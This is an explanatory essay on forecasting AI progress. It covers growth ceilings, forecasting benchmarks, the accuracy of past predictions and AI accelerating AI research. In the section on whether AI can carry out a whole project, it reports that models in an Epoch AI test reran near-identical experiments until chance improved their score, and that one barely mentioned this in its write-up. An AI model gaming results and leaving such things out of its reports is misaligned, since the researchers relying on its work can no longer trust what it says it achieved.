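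Engineers had known since the 1930s that drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, but a rocket plane passed that speed in 1947, and Concorde carried passengers at twice that speed from 1976 to 2003. Few airlines wanted Concorde because it burned so much fuel per passenger and made so much noise over land. The ceiling on airliner speed depended on fuel prices and noise laws as well as physics, and people recognised it only afterwards.

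### Why nobody has a figure for AI

The limits that people calculated in advance all apply to quantities with units, such as lumens per watt. General capability has no such unit. A benchmark's maximum score is a limit of the test, not of capability, and the time horizon has no obvious maximum.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, discusses one theoretical endpoint, called Universal AI. This ideal agent would do as well as possible on average across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. It would need unlimited computation, so nobody can build it, and the theory doesn't establish how close a real machine could come.

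People have also proposed limits based on what AI needs, and energy sets the firmest one. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A leading AI chip of 2022 did about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, chips could become more than 200,000 times as efficient before they reached Landauer's limit. The limit also applies only to the energy each operation needs, and a better algorithm can do more with each operation.

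Money will probably run short much sooner. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows at least tenfold a year. Their estimate combines three yearly trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms make each operation about three times as useful. Spending can't keep growing that fast. Americans already spend about $840 billion a year on data centres, and at that rate the total would pass the output of the whole world, roughly $120 trillion, in less than six years. But if spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still multiply effective computation by about 4.5 a year, so a shortage of money would slow AI but not stop it.

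Even with a reliable forecast of computation, we could not reliably predict capability. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective computation could bring linear gains in capability, exponential gains, or anything in between.

The supply of good human writing is limited too, though developers may overcome this by having models generate their own practice data. We also don't know how much data a system needs. The AI Futures Project responds to the example of self-driving cars by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The comparison favors the teenagers, who have already spent 16 years learning to see and move, but it does show that a good driver needs far less time on the road than Waymo's cars did.

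Some problems are hard in principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Many other problems appear to need computation that grows exponentially with their size. These limits apply to people too, so we can't use them to estimate how far AI can get ahead of us. An approximate answer is also often good enough. Some of the limits are only conjectures, and Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has recently produced candidate refutations of a well-known one, the exponential time hypothesis.

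### What the early part of a curve can show

The logistic curve is the simplest model of growth towards a ceiling. If performance starts at 1, the formula is:

y = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

Here y is performance, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t is time in years. While y is small compared with K, the curve is almost the same as the exponential e^(rt). The table uses r = 1.

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
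|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 36 | 54 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 388 | 403 |
| 8 | 97 | 2,297 | 2,981 |

One ceiling is 100 times as high as the other, but after two years performance differs by only 6%. A measurement of 6.9 at that point would fit equally well with a slightly lower growth rate of 0.97 and no ceiling. After six years, performance differs nearly fivefold.

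When a logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is below the exponential it initially follows by roughly the same percentage. It is about 6% below at 7% of the ceiling, and 50% below at half the ceiling. Detecting a ceiling early therefore requires very accurate measurements. The estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was too uncertain to reveal a slowdown by itself, even if the curve had been halfway to its ceiling. Measurements of many models together are more informative, as long as the tasks stay the same.

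In a 1994 study, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data to estimate how much data a reliable fit requires. Their rule of thumb was that, with 90% confidence, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. Time horizon estimates are much less accurate than that, and nobody knows how much of the curve they cover.

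The curve might also bend upwards. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an article from the AI Futures Project, report that people strongly disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective computation increases, which can lead to vastly different predictions. Partly for that reason, they now also forecast from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. Even a modest disagreement about the growth rate compounds quickly. If one person expects threefold growth a year and another expects tenfold, their forecasts differ by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 37 after three.

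People who extend the line should therefore say how far. One more doubling is a fairly safe assumption when the trend shows no sign of slowing, but predicting ten more requires a reason to think the ceiling is at least 1,000 times the present level.

People who announce a plateau should be able to name what will run out, or show that several new models have fallen short of the trend by more than the measurement error. The fact that every curve flattens eventually is not enough evidence. Neither is a good fit to past data, as the failed S-curve for AI's time horizon showed.

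Being wrong about the ceiling makes little difference to when growth slows. In the table's example, growth starts to slow after 4.6 years with a ceiling of 100 and after 9.2 with a ceiling of 10,000. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, a ceiling 100 times as high would delay the slowdown by only two years.

### Human ability as a ceiling

Without a physical limit to go by, some people expect AI to level off near human ability, at least at certain tasks. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far exceeds people at chess but think few real-world tasks are like chess. At many real-world tasks, they think people are already close to the limit, and they expect most of the remaining error to be irreducible because chance affects the outcome.

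"AI as Normal Technology" makes two predictions that we can check. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Irreducible error is easy to calculate in an artificial case. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose each event in a set really has a 70% chance. The best possible forecaster says 70% every time, and scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't. The average is:

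0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so even a perfect forecaster would be only slightly better. But a real election happens only once, so we never learn the true probability. Forecasting almost certainly has a ceiling, and we can't calculate where it is.

The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. Its forecasters argue that there is no single human level, since the best person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million. They write that people would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. They concede that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that there may not be much room for improvement.

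This history shows that earlier guesses at the limit were too low, but the real limit could still be close. The men's 100-metre record fell from 10.6 seconds in 1912 to 9.58 in 2009, so the record holder's average speed rose by only 11%. A car can go much faster because it doesn't depend on legs. Similarly, AI could pass the best human forecasters by a wide margin if the forecasters' errors come from human weaknesses, such as limited time to read, but not if they come from chance.

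### How the two predictions stand

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. They mentioned that the statistician Nate Silver had guessed AI would catch up in 10–15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen in one or two.

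Cowen's guess was closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

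The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI with a human baseline that is no longer updated. Good Judgment provides superforecasters to clients, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Dominus (2026) adds that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each question taken from a prediction platform, and finds that no human or AI on the leaderboard has reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore rank high on those questions mostly by copying the market price.

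Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old data by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best bots scored against a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
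| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the results he cites are public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, though Metaculus forecasters had given bots a 15% chance of winning it.

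The prediction about forecasting has not been disproved, because AI has caught up with trained people but has not meaningfully outperformed them. These scores could mean that AI is levelling off at the human limit or that it will keep improving past it. A July post in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's newsletter, predicted that two more years would settle the question.

Whether AI can become meaningfully better at forecasting may also depend on what counts as "meaningfully". Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives three rough guesses at the limit, on a scale where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. The lowest is 56, if AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple statistical models. The highest is 85, if people are as far from the limit at forecasting as they are at chess, where computers can give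 top players a handicap of more than two pawns and still win. If a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and it happened, forecasters at those two levels would, on average, have given it 54% and 62%. An AI could therefore reach the limit of what anyone can predict and still look only slightly better than the market.

We could also infer little about other fields from a limit in forecasting. No one can predict a coin toss, but that doesn't mean people are nearly perfect at medicine or engineering. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* doubts that AI forecasting will keep improving on trend, but argues that Alexander would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if the improvement stopped.

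The evidence on persuasion is thinner and less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a person or an AI model tried to influence them. The AI was more persuasive than the people even when it argued for wrong answers, which cost the quiz-takers money. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the human persuaders were ordinary participants who could earn a bonus, not trained negotiators or salespeople, and the sums were small.

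### Mathematics beyond earlier human results

Mathematics has no irreducible error of this kind, because chance plays no part in whether a proof is valid. It is also where AI has most clearly gone beyond what people had achieved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

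AI did not produce the proof alone, because Alpöge guided the approach. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so human ability was not the ceiling here.

The proof weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that AI will go far beyond people at only a few real-world tasks. Research mathematics is much less like a game than chess is, and it draws on abilities that people use in many other fields, though computers can still check its results. The proof doesn't contradict either of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, which were about forecasting and persuasion.

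### The record of forecasts

Few people expected AI to get this far in mathematics so soon. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and had expected faster progress than most people, included his own forecasts.

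| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
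| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, who were off by about 28 years. The September result was a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list that also includes the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

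FrontierMath is a useful case because its ceiling was known. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best score would reach 32% in 16 months and 97% in 2030. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025, about four months later. The forecast was wrong even though he knew the ceiling, because he underestimated how fast scores would rise.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains at low scores. On the early part of an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

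Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Greenblatt had thought a time horizon of eight hours was plausible by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours that month. Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Among older forecasts, Good's guess of 1978 for machines that design better machines and Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists were far too early.

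### How much to correct the next forecast

Six forecasts that were all too slow look like strong evidence of a bias, but they are not six independent pieces of evidence. One cause, the faster trend since 2024, probably explains much of the error in all of them. Statisticians can estimate how many independent results a set of n related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors. If ρ is 0.8, six errors count as about 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation, but Todd's explanation suggests it is high. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the field lacks the forecasts with known outcomes needed to check how well its methods work. Benchmarks become obsolete too quickly to leave many long-range forecasts to score.

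Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected both of his by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys taken a year apart. If we made every new forecast predict faster progress because the old ones were too slow, we could correct the same error twice. It makes more sense to adjust a new forecast only if it isn't already based on the recent growth rate.

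A correction to forecasts of AI capability shouldn't automatically carry over to forecasts of its economic effects. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up well, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. People who are good at extrapolating trends in AI performance may therefore have no special advantage in predicting how governments or employers will respond.

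The record supports starting from the recent trend when forecasting the next year or two of AI capability, instead of assuming a return to the slower one. It is much weaker evidence about the next ten years, because extending a trend gives the right answer every year until the trend ends. Someone who began extending the trend in airliner speed in 1936 would have been right for more than 20 years by 1958, just before airliners stopped getting faster.

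## Allowing for AI that speeds up its own development

A better AI system might help to build its successor, whereas a faster airliner doesn't help engineers design the next one. If so, forecasts based on the past trend would be too slow, even if they measured that trend accurately. Many arguments that AI will break with history, from I. J. Good's to the one in *AI 2027*, rest on this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues say that the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research.

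Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. No system can do this yet, but AI could speed up research a great deal before then if it did most of the work and people only chose the problems.

### Feedback in earlier technologies

Technologies have helped improve themselves before. Newcomen's engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper and so made it worthwhile to run more engines. In the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's engine, and Watt's engines then powered ironworks. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut very regular screws. Such lathes use a screw to guide the cutting tool, so each good lathe made it easier to build a better one.

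Computers are the closest precedent for a technology that speeds up its own development. Engineers drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor largely by hand, but nobody could lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip without software. AI now helps design chips too. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that improved circuits in production chips.

In all these cases, the technology made itself cheaper to build or run, but people still had to work out how to improve it. Engineers with cheap coal still had to find a way to waste less steam, and 57 years passed between Newcomen's engine and Watt's patent for doing so. Progress did make societies richer, so they could pay for more researchers. But it takes more than 20 years to raise and train a researcher, while a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI system in minutes.

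Historical growth rates already include the older kind of feedback, in which a technology helps people improve it. Computers helped design chips for decades while Moore's law stayed close to a steady exponential. Anyone who expects AI to break from this pattern therefore has to show that it can take over the research.

### A simple model

Let A be the level of a technology and R the amount of research effort. A common way to model progress is:

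growth rate of A = k × R^a × A^(−b)

The growth rate is a percentage per year, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, partly because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology improves. If b is 0.5 and research effort stays constant, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the last.

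Older technologies could avoid that slowdown because research effort grew. If research effort grows by n% a year, the technology's growth rate settles at about a × n / b. With the same exponents, 5% more research each year leads to the technology improving by 6% a year. A growing number of researchers is therefore enough to sustain exponential progress without feedback.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that R rises in proportion to A. The second assumption makes sense if A stands for algorithmic efficiency, because halving the computation that an AI researcher needs lets a company run twice as many on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a − b), and each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The growth rate rises if a is greater than b and falls if a is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

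| Who does the research | a | b | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |

A modest change in b determines whether progress by AI researchers accelerates or fades. When it accelerates, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds 15 years, so A would become infinite at year 15. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and expect real-world obstacles to slow it long before then.

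Past research gives some idea of b. When growth is steady, b/a equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so b/a was about one-fifth. For the American economy as a whole, it was about three. The model implies that if machines had done all the research, progress would have accelerated in chips but slowed in the wider economy. Nobody knows whether AI research is more like chip research or research in the wider economy.

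### Experiments that need computing power

The most serious omission from the model is experiments. Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, and better algorithms don't create more chips to train them on. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

R = √(labour × computing power)

If labour rises in proportion to A but computing power is fixed, R rises only as the square root of A, so an a of 0.6 has the same effect as 0.3 would. With b at 0.5, each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last instead of 7% less time, so a fixed supply of chips turns acceleration into a slowdown. But AI companies keep buying chips, and better algorithms make some experiments cheaper, so the limit on computing power probably slows progress less than this calculation implies.

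The model also leaves out ceilings, and any parts of research that AI can't do, which could hold back the rest.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same equal weighting to work backwards from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. She assumes this requires researchers to improve algorithms two to three times as fast as before. Under equal weighting, their labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the figure to about ten, meaning that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic. Her simplest extrapolation, which she calls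 naive, assumes the acceleration keeps compounding and leads to superintelligence within a year.

Others disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses about five times, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. Anthropic estimated about 40 times, roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed. In the simple model, those figures correspond to values of a of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. If b were 0.3, automated research would accelerate under the first two estimates and slow down under Anthropic's.

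### AI's share of the research at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the share of AI research that AI already does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised.

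A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

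The company therefore used its own model to rate its own model. The rise from 1% to 26% may also look more abrupt than the underlying change, since a small improvement can move many tasks from just below the threshold for "led" to just above it. The figure measures only who did the work and doesn't show how much faster the work went.

Evidence of speed is less direct. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median guess among 130 research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it. Assuming that new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the code that researchers' output has more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

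METR had better access. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the doubled pace. The team tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

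A comment in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers an alternative explanation for why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. The speedup could be the same benefit from reasoning models that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, just once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research.

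This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's does, but their predictions should diverge over the next year or so. A single improvement in training would leave Anthropic progressing steadily at its new rate, while strong feedback would make it speed up again. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models does not help distinguish between them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

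### Whether AI can carry out a whole project

AI is already better than people at some research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

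Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

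AI did much worse when Epoch AI's researchers tested whether it could match a recent human invention. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that they gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new method of training a language model after its initial training. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper describing the human method it was measured against. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. According to the full report (Owen, 2026), Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no useful improvement.

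Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up barely mentioned them. If people have to check every result carefully enough to catch this, they lose some of the time that AI saves them. Two newer models did not fully match the human paper, even though they had probably seen it in training.

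The standard was demanding because the researchers compared the models with a human method that had worked, and most human ideas don't. Still, the task had a clear numerical score, so AI's weakness in research extends to work that a computer can grade.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work with no such score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference, and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

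The agents did all the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their credit. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the researchers gave it one of the two questions.

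Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and his fellow researcher Narayanan are also the leading advocates of the view that AI is a normal technology. But the scores were not close to the threshold, and other teams can repeat the test with newer papers and models. Newer models may well do better, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for an employee.

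These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people choose the problems and throw away bad results. But they are evidence against assuming that R already rises in proportion to A, because people still do a part of the research that AI can't.

Anthropic argues that this part may matter less than it seems, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company also sees signs that AI's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when a researcher was about to go off course and asked models what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that choosing moments when people had made poor decisions favours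 the AI, so only the improvement between models is informative.

### A century of progress in a decade

In some forecasts, AI speeds up all research, not just AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think advanced AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show what that would mean, they imagine everything since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first Moon landing would have come in 1929, and the first atomic bomb about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

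Their argument is about the supply of research labour. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. AI's contribution would be barely noticeable at first, then quickly dominate. For example, if AI did 1% as much research as people and its output grew tenfold a year, it would match people after two years and do 100 times as much after four.

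As a rough estimate from the simple model, ignoring that ideas get harder to find, progress ten times as fast requires 46 times as much research effort if a is 0.6, and about 2,200 times as much if a is 0.3. At tenfold growth a year, reaching the larger amount takes less than two years longer. If AI labour can replace human researchers and keeps growing that fast, even sharply diminishing returns would not delay the forecast for long.

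The main objection is that more labour can't speed up slow experiments such as clinical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect progress to accelerate most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development and particle physics. A century of progress in a decade could therefore be an accurate estimate for some fields but far too high for others.

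As Narayanan notes, researchers also crowd around popular ideas, and thousands of copies of one AI model might well produce even more similar ideas. More papers also make the good ones harder to find. Kirgis and colleagues report that a leading AI conference twice tested its reviewing by giving the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis and colleagues expect a flood of AI-generated papers to make reviewing worse.

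Discoveries then have to reach people. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. American regulators held a key approval meeting almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They had to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, and faster science would not have changed that rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect institutions to be slow. But they think discoveries, including new weapons, will arrive anyway and leave governments much less time to decide what to do about them.
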